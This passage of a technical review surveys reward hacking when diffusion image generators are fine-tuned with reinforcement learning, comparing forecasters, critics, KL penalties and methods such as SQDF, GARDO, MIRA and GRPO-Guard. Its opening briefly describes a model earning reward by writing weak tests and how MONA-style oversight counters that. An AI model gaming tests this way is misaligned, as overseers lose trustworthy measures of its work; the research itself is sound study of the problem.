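Immediate credit helps here but harms image generation. Suppose weak tests lead to a final reward of 1.0 for a program worth only 0.4, while thorough tests lead to a reward of 0.8 for a program worth 0.8. Training on the final reward favours weak tests. If the overseer gives weak tests 0.3 and thorough tests 0.8, immediate credit favours thorough tests. In the earlier image example, the forecast was the inflated score, so immediate credit led to the wrong choice.

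The two settings differ in which score is more trustworthy. MONA is meant for tasks where a model can corrupt the final reward through a multi-step plan, but the overseer can still judge single actions sensibly. For images, the score of the finished output is usually the better guide, and the optimiser can inflate the forecast in one step.

The overseer's judgement must come from an understanding of the action and cannot depend on the reward that the action later brings. If the trainer estimated the judgement by running the model to the end and scoring the result, as Deng and colleagues do for images, weak tests would again receive the inflated reward of 1.0. MONA does not prevent a model from fooling the overseer with a single action, and it may also miss good strategies whose benefits the overseer fails to foresee.

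## Better forecasts and limits on optimisation

Some researchers address errors in the predicted score by replacing the one-step prediction with a better forecast of the finished image or its score. Others accept an imperfect score and limit how far an optimiser can increase it. Better forecasts cannot correct the reward model's own mistakes. Limiting optimisation can reduce the damage from any bad score, but it usually slows learning or lowers the reward.

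### Forecasting one sharp image

A consistency model is a network that maps a noisy state to the end of the generator's deterministic path in one call. It is trained to predict that endpoint rather than the average of the possible images, so its output is much sharper than a one-step prediction. Deng and colleagues obtained such endpoints by running all the remaining steps. A consistency model approximates them with the computation of one step, but it must be trained first.

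Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, use a frozen consistency model to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each update of their method, SQDF, works as follows:

1. The trainer takes a noisy state from a store of earlier samples, and the generator takes one random step from it.
2. The consistency model turns the new state into a clean image, which the reward model scores.
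3. The gradient passes back through both models to the new state, and from there to the generator's weights.
4. A KL penalty keeps the step close to the one the original model would take.

Under ReFL, the generator could raise the score by changing its own predictions. SQDF prevents this by keeping the forecaster's weights fixed, so the generator can raise the score only by moving to a different state.

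The consistency model outputs one possible image, although Kang and colleagues describe it as a more accurate posterior mean. In the toy case, a perfect consistency model returns +1 for every positive state and −1 for every negative one. With the reward 1 − x², the forecast score is therefore 0 everywhere, and the false push towards 0 disappears. But with the reward 1 − x² + 0.1x, the gradient is also zero everywhere except at the jump, so it doesn't push the optimiser towards +1, even though +1 has the higher reward. A real network smooths the jump, but it still forecasts a single ending where several are possible.

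In a direct comparison, SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with the consistency model and 7.10 with one-step predictions. This score was the training reward, so the better forecast made optimisation more effective. Variety was slightly lower with the consistency model (0.58 against 0.62 on one measure), perhaps only because the reward was higher. The comparison includes no held-out measure of quality. Completing the image in two deterministic steps also beat the one-step prediction, but four steps made training unstable.

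Another experiment does report held-out metrics. In it, the trainer could query the aesthetic model only a limited number of times and had to learn a substitute from its scores. SEIKO, an earlier method, backpropagates from finished images and also has a KL penalty.

| Method | Aesthetic (reward) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
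| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

At nearly the same reward, SQDF's images matched their prompts far better than SEIKO's. Forecast error cannot explain SEIKO's failure, since SEIKO scores finished images. SQDF's advantage probably comes from its other features, such as its store of old samples and a discount that gives noisy steps less weight. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but prompt matching and variety dropped sharply.

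### Forecasting many possible images

Flow maps generalise consistency models by allowing jumps between any two points on the deterministic path. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* that such a map cannot represent the posterior, because it always returns the same image for the same state. They add fresh noise as a second input, so each call returns a different posterior sample.

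Training this network on data requires two noisy copies of a real image, made with independent noise. The network takes both copies as input and learns the velocity that leads from the second copy to the clean image. The real image is a posterior sample given the first copy, so the network learns to turn fresh noise into posterior samples. Another loss makes one long jump agree with many short ones.

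In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) get a similar network from an existing generator. Their method relies on averaging two noisy copies of one image into a single, less noisy copy. For example, two copies at t = 0.5 contain as much information as one at about t = 0.41. To draw a posterior sample, they hold x_t fixed, start a second copy from pure noise, and denoise it step by step, each time giving the existing generator the average of the two. They then train a network to do this in a single step.

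Both methods can supply, with little compute, the posterior samples needed to estimate the exponential form of the value. As the number of samples grows, the estimate removes both approximations in the chain that Jain and colleagues wrote out, provided the network samples the posterior correctly. With few samples, the estimate can miss rare outcomes. If one possible ending in a thousand has a very high reward, 64 samples will miss it about 94% of the time. The limit that Dandapanthula and Boffi proved for k-sample steering still applies, however fast the sampling is.

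Holderrieth and colleagues tested this exact version on small or class-labelled image sets. On reconstruction tasks, it gave better results than one-step predictions with the same amount of computation. For large text-to-image models, they used Weighted Diamond Maps, which need only an ordinary flow map. This method adds noise to x_t, maps the result to a clean image z, and corrects for z not being a true posterior sample. The correction includes the term −‖x_t − (1 − t)·z‖²/(2t²), which penalises images that could not plausibly have produced x_t.

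With the full correction, the estimate converges to the right gradient. At high resolution, however, the correction terms far outweighed the reward, so Holderrieth and colleagues weighted samples by reward alone and rescaled each part of the gradient to the same length. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover this simplified method.

The table shows its results on a flow-map version of FLUX.1-dev. The reward combined ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP, and GenEval was held out. Each guided or best-of-n result is for the highest-reward image that the method produced.

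| Method | GenEval (held out) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.57 | 11 |
| Guidance through the deterministic flow map | 0.74 | 46 |
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 703 |
| Weighted Diamond Maps | 0.79 | 483 |

Most of the improvement came from the deterministic map, and the last 0.05 took ten times as long. Weighted Diamond Maps compared more favourably with best-of-n on SANA-Sprint, a faster generator, where they raised GenEval from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds.

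Potaptchik and colleagues report that one steered sample beat the best of 1,000 unguided ones on several rewards, which shows how strongly a sampler can optimise when its forecasts are good. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples changes the distribution by at most 5.9 nats of KL divergence, whereas guidance has no such built-in limit. If the reward model overrates some kind of sharp image, accurate posterior samples will help the optimiser reach those images more efficiently.

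### Learning the final score from noisy states

A critic skips the image and predicts the final score directly. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, build one from a copy of the generator by adding a small output network. They run the current generator to the end, score the finished images, and train the critic on every noisy state along the way to minimise

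(V(x_t, t, c) − final reward)²

An ideal critic therefore returns each state's value, which is the average final score from that state. In the toy case with reward 1 − x², it would learn to return 0 everywhere. The critic has no Jensen gap and never takes a blurred image as input.

Like StitchVM, though, the critic can become outdated as the generator changes. Suppose a state used to lead to a good image half the time, but training has since corrected the later steps and now it always does. A critic trained on the old outcomes would still rate the state at 0.5, so training would steer the generator away from it. Liang and colleagues therefore keep updating the critic along with the generator.

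Whether a forecaster should predict the current generator's outputs depends on how the method uses the forecasts. Methods that aim directly for the reward-tilted distribution need forecasts of what the original model would produce, because the original model defines that distribution. A frozen forecaster is right for these methods in principle, but it may be inaccurate in states that the original model rarely reached. Ordinary policy-gradient training needs forecasts of what the current generator will produce.

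Liang and colleagues trained the critic alone for a short time before training the generator. With GenEval as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.639 after 15 of these warm-up rounds, 0.593 after 100, and 0.542 without any. The 100-round warm-up may have tied the critic too closely to the old generator or left less time to train the new one.

They also compared their critic with critics that look at images reconstructed from noisy states. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, training with their critic reached a final score of 0.391, while training with reconstructed-image critics built from CLIP, HPSv2.1 and BLIP (another image-and-text model) reached between 0.332 and 0.361. The reconstructed-image critics also took about three times as long to compute a value, because they had to decode each state into an image. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 0.378, so training with poor forecasts gave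 lower scores than training with none. However, these are all scores on the training reward, so they cannot show whether the images improved.

The critic's gradient can also guide sampling. A single guided sample beat best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As with any neural reward, the gradient may point towards states that the critic overrates.

### Reward models for noisy images

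Reward models trained on noisy images also avoid the blurred prediction, but they have a different training target. *DRM* trains a model built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to predict which of two noisy images people preferred when they compared the clean versions. An ideal model would learn the probability that people prefer the clean image behind one noisy state to the clean image behind another. The training images come from existing datasets rather than the generator being trained, so the scores don't adjust when the generator changes.

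Accuracy fell only slightly at first as noise increased. The model picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time on clean images, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750, the noisiest level tested, compared with 50% for guessing.

During training, DRM draws several next states from one noisy state and reinforces those with the highest scores. It rewards the score instead of the gain, which, as with RDPO, does not change their ranking. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

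| Reward and method | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| HPSv3, final score only | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM, final score only | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM, score at every step | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Scoring every step improved all three metrics, and the paper reports that GRPO needed about 3.5 times as many GPU hours to converge. None of the three metrics was the reward in the DRM runs, but DRM was trained on data from the same collections of human preferences as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3, so all four models may share some biases. The paper has no comparison with one-step predictions.

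Chen and colleagues used a similar latent reward model in Flash-DMD to rank candidates at the two noisiest of four steps. They alternated this preference training with distillation, which pulls the four-step generator towards its slower teacher. More frequent distillation limited both the gain in PickScore and the loss in HPSv2. With one preference update per distillation update, PickScore rose from 0.2322 to 0.2330 while HPSv2 fell from 0.2960 to 0.2945. With ten, PickScore rose to 0.2344 but HPSv2 fell to 0.2874.

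### How a KL penalty works

That distillation loss is one form of KL penalty. In reinforcement learning, trainers usually compute the penalty at each denoising step. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian, so if the new and original models add the same amount of noise, the divergence is

‖μ_new − μ_original‖²/(2σ²)

where μ is the mean of the next state and σ the standard deviation of the added noise. The trainer multiplies this by a strength β and subtracts it from the reward. The best possible result is the reward-tilted distribution with λ = 1/β.

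This result shows how the penalty protects quality and why it also holds training back. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two images under the tilted distribution:

p_tilt(x¹)/p_tilt(x²) = (p(x¹)/p(x²))·exp((r(x¹) − r(x²))/β)

If the original model produces x¹ a hundred times less often than x², then x¹ needs a reward 4.6β higher to become equally common. The penalty is the same whether x¹ is a meaningless pattern that the reward model overrates or a correct image of eleven objects that the original model almost never produces, so it holds back real improvements as well as errors. It also grows as the generator moves away from the original, until it cancels most of the push from the reward. Because the penalty is summed over steps, it can even penalise a new sequence of steps that leads to the same finished image.

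Liang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues but unlike Liu and colleagues, conclude that the penalty only delays over-optimisation. They found that runs with and without it showed similar faults at comparable rewards, but their evidence is a visual comparison. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation partly to the form of the penalty, which tends to concentrate training on a few kinds of output.

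### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, He and colleagues calculate the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the training reward. They then subtract its average share on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic model, to get the image's uncertainty. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 50% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.45. Only the images with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty.

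The method replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold or enough updates have gone by. This keeps the penalty from stopping progress, but the penalty then limits only how fast the generator changes, not how far it can move from the original model. If every round reached its optimum before the reference moved, after n rounds the result would be the original distribution multiplied by exp(n·r/β), the same as dividing the penalty weight β by n.

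Finally, GARDO gives more credit to good images that differ from the others in their group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 updates with GenEval as the reward. None of the trained versions divides advantages by the standard deviation, because that step can magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal rewards.

| Method | GenEval (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
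|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity credit | 0.95 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and kept much more of the image quality. A trade-off between reward and quality remained, since the ordinary penalty gave better PickScore and HPSv3 scores but a lower reward. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests than ImageReward, because GARDO uses ImageReward during training to decide which images to penalise. The weakness of this design is that GARDO treats an image as safe if all three reward models overrate it.

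A counting test by He and colleagues supports the claim that the ordinary penalty can block new abilities. They trained models on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model was right 1% of the time. Training with a strong penalty on every image raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%.

### Closeness in noise and closeness in images

Some methods leave the generator unchanged and optimise its input noise. They generate a finished image, score it, and adjust the noise to raise the score. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) keeps the noise statistically ordinary, which is meant to keep the image ordinary too.

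*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar starting noise does not guarantee similar images. It includes real prompts for which tiny changes to the noise produce clearly different images. The same happens in the toy case, where a deterministic sampler that starts at 0.01 ends at +1, while one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1.

MIRA therefore penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. Let s be the generator's score function, the direction in which an unfinished image becomes more probable. The penalty is the sum over all steps of

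σ_t²·(‖s with the original noise‖² − ‖s with the new noise‖²)

This requires no extra network, but every image takes 50 rounds of optimisation with 100 sampling steps each. The estimate can also be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and two very different images can have the same sum and receive no penalty. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of the estimate to future work.

MIRA's results are nevertheless good. With an aesthetic reward, its images stayed closer to the original model's than DNO's did, with a distance of 0.063 against 0.281 on CMMD, a measure of the difference between two sets of images. MIRA's average aesthetic reward was lower than DNO's, yet people preferred its images in 80.3% of comparisons. On the larger generator SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, they preferred MIRA in only 55.8%. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures without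 the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the main subjects visible.

### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Sequential Monte Carlo methods are particle methods that try to sample from the reward-tilted distribution instead of maximising the reward. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this approach to both image generators and diffusion language models. An earlier example is Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), which Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Dongmin Park published in 2025. As *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains, DAS moves its particles through a series of intermediate targets:

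p_t(x_t)·exp(λ_t·r(predicted clean output))

The strength λ_t rises from 0 at pure noise to λ at the clean image. At each step, the reward gradient shifts the particles. The method then copies or drops them according to weights that correct for the shift and the change of target.

DAS uses ordinary one-step predictions, yet with unlimited particles it samples exactly from the tilted distribution. The reason is the same cancellation as in the shaping theorem. Apart from the correction for the shift, the weight for a step is

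exp(λ_{t−1}·(predicted score after the step) − λ_t·(predicted score before it))

The intermediate scores cancel when multiplied along a whole trajectory, leaving exp(λ·r(x_0)). A particle that gains weight from an inflated prediction loses it when the finished image scores lower.

With few particles, the correction may come too late. In the earlier example, state A has a predicted score of 0.9 and a final score of 0.5, while B has 0.5 and 0.8. If λ_t is already 5 when four particles are at A and four at B, each particle at A has e², or about 7.4, times the weight of one at B. If the method then draws eight new particles independently according to these weights, it loses every copy of B 36% of the time, and later reweighting cannot bring B back. With 32 particles at each state, this happens about 0.03% of the time. Better value estimates would reduce the problem, which is one reason Holderrieth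 and colleagues also propose using their posterior samples in sequential Monte Carlo.

Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with DAS at equal running time, using a language model as the judge. DAS did better when the reward was an aesthetic score, with MIRA winning 38% of comparisons, but MIRA won 78% when the reward was darkness and 80% when it was brightness. DAS used eight particles and 23.9 GB of memory, while MIRA used 9.0 GB. DAS may have done worse on the two artificial rewards because it had so few particles, but even exact sampling would darken the images when the reward is darkness, because the tilted distribution gives more weight to whatever the reward model scores highly.

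### Scoring only finished outputs

The simplest remedy is to leave forecasts out of the reward, as in Flow-GRPO. The optimiser then can't gain from an undecided state, a blurred average or an outdated critic. However, each score requires a full run, and every step receives equal credit. A critic can still reduce the noise if the trainer uses its forecast for the current state only as a baseline, because errors in the baseline don't change the average update.

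Better forecasts do not fix the reward model's own flaws. In He and colleagues' table, the run without a penalty applied the reward only to finished images, and its HPSv3 score still fell from 9.70 to 6.91. When they rewarded legible text instead, again without a penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3 fell to 8.11 and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern with GenEval. The images contained the requested objects but often lacked backgrounds. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward restored richer scenes and delayed the problem. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early.

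## Telling this failure from other causes of reward hacking

He et al. applied the reward only to finished images, and image quality still fell. Bad images after training therefore don't prove that a generator has learned to inflate its predicted scores. The damage can also come from the reward model, from the way training updates the generator, or from differences between prompts, and each cause needs a different fix.

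### Flaws that remain on finished images

The clearest evidence that reward models can themselves cause reward hacking comes from a generator with no denoising steps. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. It never produces a predicted clean output, so training cannot exploit one.

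The experiments tested four rewards: the preference model HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Each reward mainly improved its own kind of metric. Training on the detector lowered aesthetic and preference scores, while training on HPS made the objects less accurate. All four rewards also produced structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

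The researchers tested whether reward models detect such faults by collecting 202 pairs of images, each pairing a faulty image with a sound one for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than chance, and ImageReward in 133. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. DeQA, the quality metric that several earlier comparisons used as a held-out check, scored the sound image higher in only 104, so a steady DeQA score doesn't rule out faults of this kind.

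Hong and colleagues then asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. The resulting reward ranked 161 pairs correctly. Adding it to HPS during training raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58. But the untrained generator scored 0.36, so by this measure training on HPS alone had improved realism despite the faults.

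The type of reward affects what goes wrong. Liang and colleagues found that human-preference rewards tend to produce recurring styles and colours. Rewards that a program can check usually did more harm, such as making outputs repeat whatever structure earned the reward. *NormGuard* (2026) lists sharp reward landscapes as a further explanation from the literature. These also make possible the adversarial gradients described earlier.

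### When clipping fails

GRPO's clipping depends on an importance ratio, which is the probability of a denoising step under the new generator divided by its probability under the slightly older version that produced the training images. GRPO stops reinforcing a good step once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and stops discouraging a bad step once it falls below 1 − ε.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the upper limit never took effect in Flow-GRPO. The lower limit did, but almost only at the last step. They trace the imbalance to the Gaussian form of each step. In one dimension, the logarithm of the ratio is

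log(ratio) = −d²/2 − d·z

where z is the random noise in the step and d is how far the step's mean has moved between the two versions, in standard deviations of that noise. The first term is always negative. With d = 1, about 69% of the ratios are below 1.

The paper concludes that the average ratio is below 1, but the formula gives an average of exactly 1, because a few large ratios balance the many small ones. The measured averages did fall below 1, which would happen if the training code averages the logarithm over all the coordinates of an image. The random term then nearly cancels, while the negative term remains.

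Gradient sizes also differed between steps by a factor of about 20 and were largest at low noise. The researchers' method, GRPO-Guard, adds back the missing d²/2, makes the spread of the ratios more even across steps, and reweights the steps so that gradient sizes differ by a factor of about 2.5.

The table compares GRPO-Guard with the standard methods, which are Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the similar DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev. The held-out score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward relative to the original model, which scores 1. No run used a KL penalty.

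| Generator and reward | Reward, standard | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Held-out, standard | Held-out, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

At nearly the same reward, GRPO-Guard had a higher held-out score in all five comparisons. The reward model alone therefore doesn't determine how much quality a generator loses. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was three times lower for GRPO-Guard on Stable Diffusion. In a separate test on text accuracy, correcting only the shift in the ratios considerably slowed the loss of quality.

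The supplement to the conference version of *GRPO-Guard* (2026) repeats the text task with a KL penalty. The penalty made Flow-GRPO learn much more slowly, and GRPO-Guard still reached a higher held-out score when both methods used the penalty.

Failed clipping lets training push too hard towards whatever the reward model favours, but it cannot by itself give a bad image a high score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct the reward model's own flaws.

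One over-optimised generator made poor one-step predictions even though its training had never scored a prediction. At high noise, the predictions contained little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and the layout seemed to settle too early. Poor predictions are therefore not evidence that a generator learned to exploit a reward computed on them.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists GRPO's normalisation as a cause of over-optimisation. Four images with scores of 0.601, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.599 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

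### Prompts with different attainable scores

A good image for one prompt may score lower than a good image for another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with the same target score for every prompt therefore causes reward hacking. For example, if good images for a prompt can score at most 0.7 and the target is 0.9, the generator can reach the target only by exploiting the reward model.

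The loss they criticise is C − R(x), where C is the target and R(x) is the weighted sum of the rewards. C is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient, and a target of 0.9 leads to the same updates as a target of 100. The problem with this loss is that it favours a higher score no matter how high the score already is. Their argument applies better to a loss such as max(0, λ − r(x_0)), which *LeapAlign* (2026) uses to limit reward hacking. The gradient of this loss is zero once the score passes λ, but a single λ may be too high for some prompts.

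Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. These ranges show what the current generator achieves, and a good image may be able to score higher.

Their own method sets targets for each prompt. Before training, it generates 50 images per prompt and keeps those that no other image beats on the rewards taken together. Training then moves the scores of new images towards those of the saved ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the smallest total distance between pairs. Every 100 updates, a vision-language model checks sample images for damage. If it detects any, it removes the reward model that seems responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. All rewards are computed on finished images, so errors in predicting the clean image don't affect them.

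With the full method, 17.1% of images beat the original generator's on all four rewards, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum of the rewards. Two simpler versions used the prompt-specific targets without optimal transport and reached 13.7% and 10.8%, so respecting each prompt's limit made little difference by itself.

Removing unreliable reward models may have mattered more. The inspector removed HPS after 200 updates and CLIP after 600. CLIP lasted longer even though it predicted human choices less accurately (60%, versus 73% for HPS), so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fully predict how soon training will exploit it.

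### Do final-only rewards cause hacking?

Savani and colleagues warn against rewarding predicted scores at intermediate steps. Two other groups attribute reward hacking to training on only the final score, and report that signals from intermediate steps reduce it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argue that a final-only reward ignores the step-by-step nature of denoising and so encourages overfitting. Their method, TDPO, gives each step a "temporal reward" of

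r(x_0) − f(x_t)

where f is a small network that forecasts the final score from the noisy state before the step. If the forecast is 0.6 and the finished image scores 0.8, the step gets 0.2. Despite its name, this reward is the final score minus a baseline, so training gains nothing by inflating the forecast.

The TDPO paper measured over-optimisation by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and plotting the score from a second, held-out reward model against it. At the same training reward, TDPO had higher held-out scores than AlignProp and DDPO, the method from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which credits every step with the final score. TDPO-R, a version that periodically resets the active neurons in the forecasting network, did better still. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimisation worse.

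TDPO updates the generator 100 times per round of sampling, while standard DDPO updates it twice. When Zhang and colleagues raised DDPO to 100 updates, it learned faster but over-optimised more, so frequent updates don't explain TDPO's advantage. The baseline may have helped by reducing noise, which would let the generator reach a given reward with fewer unnecessary changes.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, blame reward hacking on repeating the final score at every step, which they argue encourages shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward without improving the image. But the number of steps is fixed, so repetition multiplies every image's score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. Over 50 steps, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become totals of 40 and 30. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) also says that repeating the final score makes hacking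 worse, but it comes from largely the same group, so it is not independent support.

Yan and colleagues' method, SGPO, divides generation into three stages, based on the noise level and on how quickly the CLIP score of the predicted image changes:

- **Early steps** earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
- **Middle steps** earn the finished image's preference score plus a bonus for exploration.
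- **Late steps** incur a penalty if the predicted image differs from the original generator's output for the same prompt.

The preference score still comes from the finished image, but the bonus is the change in the predicted image's CLIP score multiplied by the squared distance between successive predictions. A generator could therefore collect a bonus without raising the CLIP score overall. For example, if the CLIP score rises by 0.02 when the squared distance is 4, then falls by 0.02 when the squared distance is 1, the score ends where it started but the net bonus is 0.06. The paper does not report whether this happens.

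Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6, then compared the resulting models on other metrics. LPIPS here measures variety, and lower FID is better.

| Method | Aesthetic (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
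| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

SGPO lost the least quality and improved PickScore and ImageReward. TDPO had the worst ImageReward, CLIP, FID and LPIPS of the seven trained methods. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who found that TDPO kept a higher ImageReward than DDPO when training on the same aesthetic score. Their generator was slightly older, and they trained it on animal prompts until it reached higher aesthetic scores, which may explain part of the conflict.

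The comparison also slightly favours SGPO because TDPO had optimised further, raising its aesthetic score by 0.56 compared with SGPO's 0.45. No FID is given for the original generator, which suggests that FID measures distance from that generator's images. SGPO's late penalty directly rewards staying close to those images.

*PAST* (2026) likewise reports less hacking with extra rewards at intermediate stages, but its evidence consists of sample images.

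TDPO subtracts its forecast from the reward, and SGPO takes its preference score from the finished image, so their results do not contradict Savani and colleagues' warning, which concerns a different signal. The results also do not show that rewarding only the final output is the root cause of hacking. Hong and colleagues' generator over-optimised without any denoising steps, and Deng and colleagues' DenseGRPO had lower DeQA scores than Flow-GRPO even though it rewarded every step separately.

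### Three curves to record during training

Researchers could separate the main causes by recording three measurements at regular intervals, with the same prompts and starting noise each time: the reward model's score for the predicted clean output at several noise levels, its score for the finished image, and a quality rating from people or a held-out metric.

| Predicted score | Finished score | Held-out quality | Likely explanation |
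|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat or falling | Training games the predictions |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Training exploits the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The images are improving |

Logging has to begin before training, because the predicted and finished scores may already differ. In the toy case with reward 1 − x², the predicted score at t = 0.5 averages about 0.45 under ordinary sampling, while every finished output scores 0. This initial gap is forecast error. If training then raises the predicted score to 1 and the finished outputs still score 0, the additional gap of about 0.55 is exploitation.

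With real images, the predicted score often starts below the finished score, because blurred early predictions tend to score low. Suppose training raises the predicted score from 0.20 to 0.55 while the finished score stays at 0.60. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, but the output has not improved. A researcher who looked only for predictions that score too high would miss this, because the predicted score never exceeds the finished score.

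Scoring the same intermediate states with a frozen copy of the original network would help show whether training has found higher-scoring states or has taught the network to make higher-scoring predictions.

The third curve is the hardest to measure well. In Wang and colleagues' PickScore run, the held-out score for Flow-GRPO rose to 1.16, yet the images had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. In a run reported by Ba and colleagues, experts saw hacking caused by HPS begin at update 200. The average HPS score for the prompt they tracked was 0.256 at update 100, 0.253 at update 200 and 0.224 at update 500, so it was falling even though the experts blamed that reward for the hacking. Asking people to compare images from several checkpoints would be safer than relying on scores alone.

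Averages can also hide differences between prompts. If quality rises by 0.1 for half of the prompts and falls by 0.1 for the rest, the average doesn't change. Separate curves for each prompt would reveal this. The problem that GRPO-Guard addresses would show up in a record of how often each clipping limit takes effect.

### Changing only the forecaster

The three curves can still mislead because a generator that produces less varied images also produces less blurred predictions, so its predicted scores may rise even if training never rewards those predictions. A controlled comparison would train the same generator twice with the same reward model, prompts, sampler and update rule, scoring one-step predictions in one run and completed images in the other.

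If the predicted score rises while the finished score stays flat in the first run only, the forecaster is the likely cause. If both runs lose the same amount of held-out quality at the same finished score, the reward model or the update rule is the more likely cause. Comparing the runs only after equal numbers of updates would be misleading, because a better forecaster can raise the finished score faster and so start exploiting the reward model's weaknesses sooner. *LeapAlign* scores the generated image instead of a one-step prediction and still limits the reward, which fits the view that the reward model can be exploited even with a better forecast.

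No published study appears to report all three curves. Deng and colleagues come close to the controlled experiment by comparing one-step predictions with full completion, but they don't track predicted scores or held-out quality for each forecaster. Wang and colleagues plot the training reward and the held-out score of finished images throughout training, but show their one-step predictions only as pictures. Scoring those predictions at each checkpoint would provide the third curve and show how much predicted scores change when training does not reward them.
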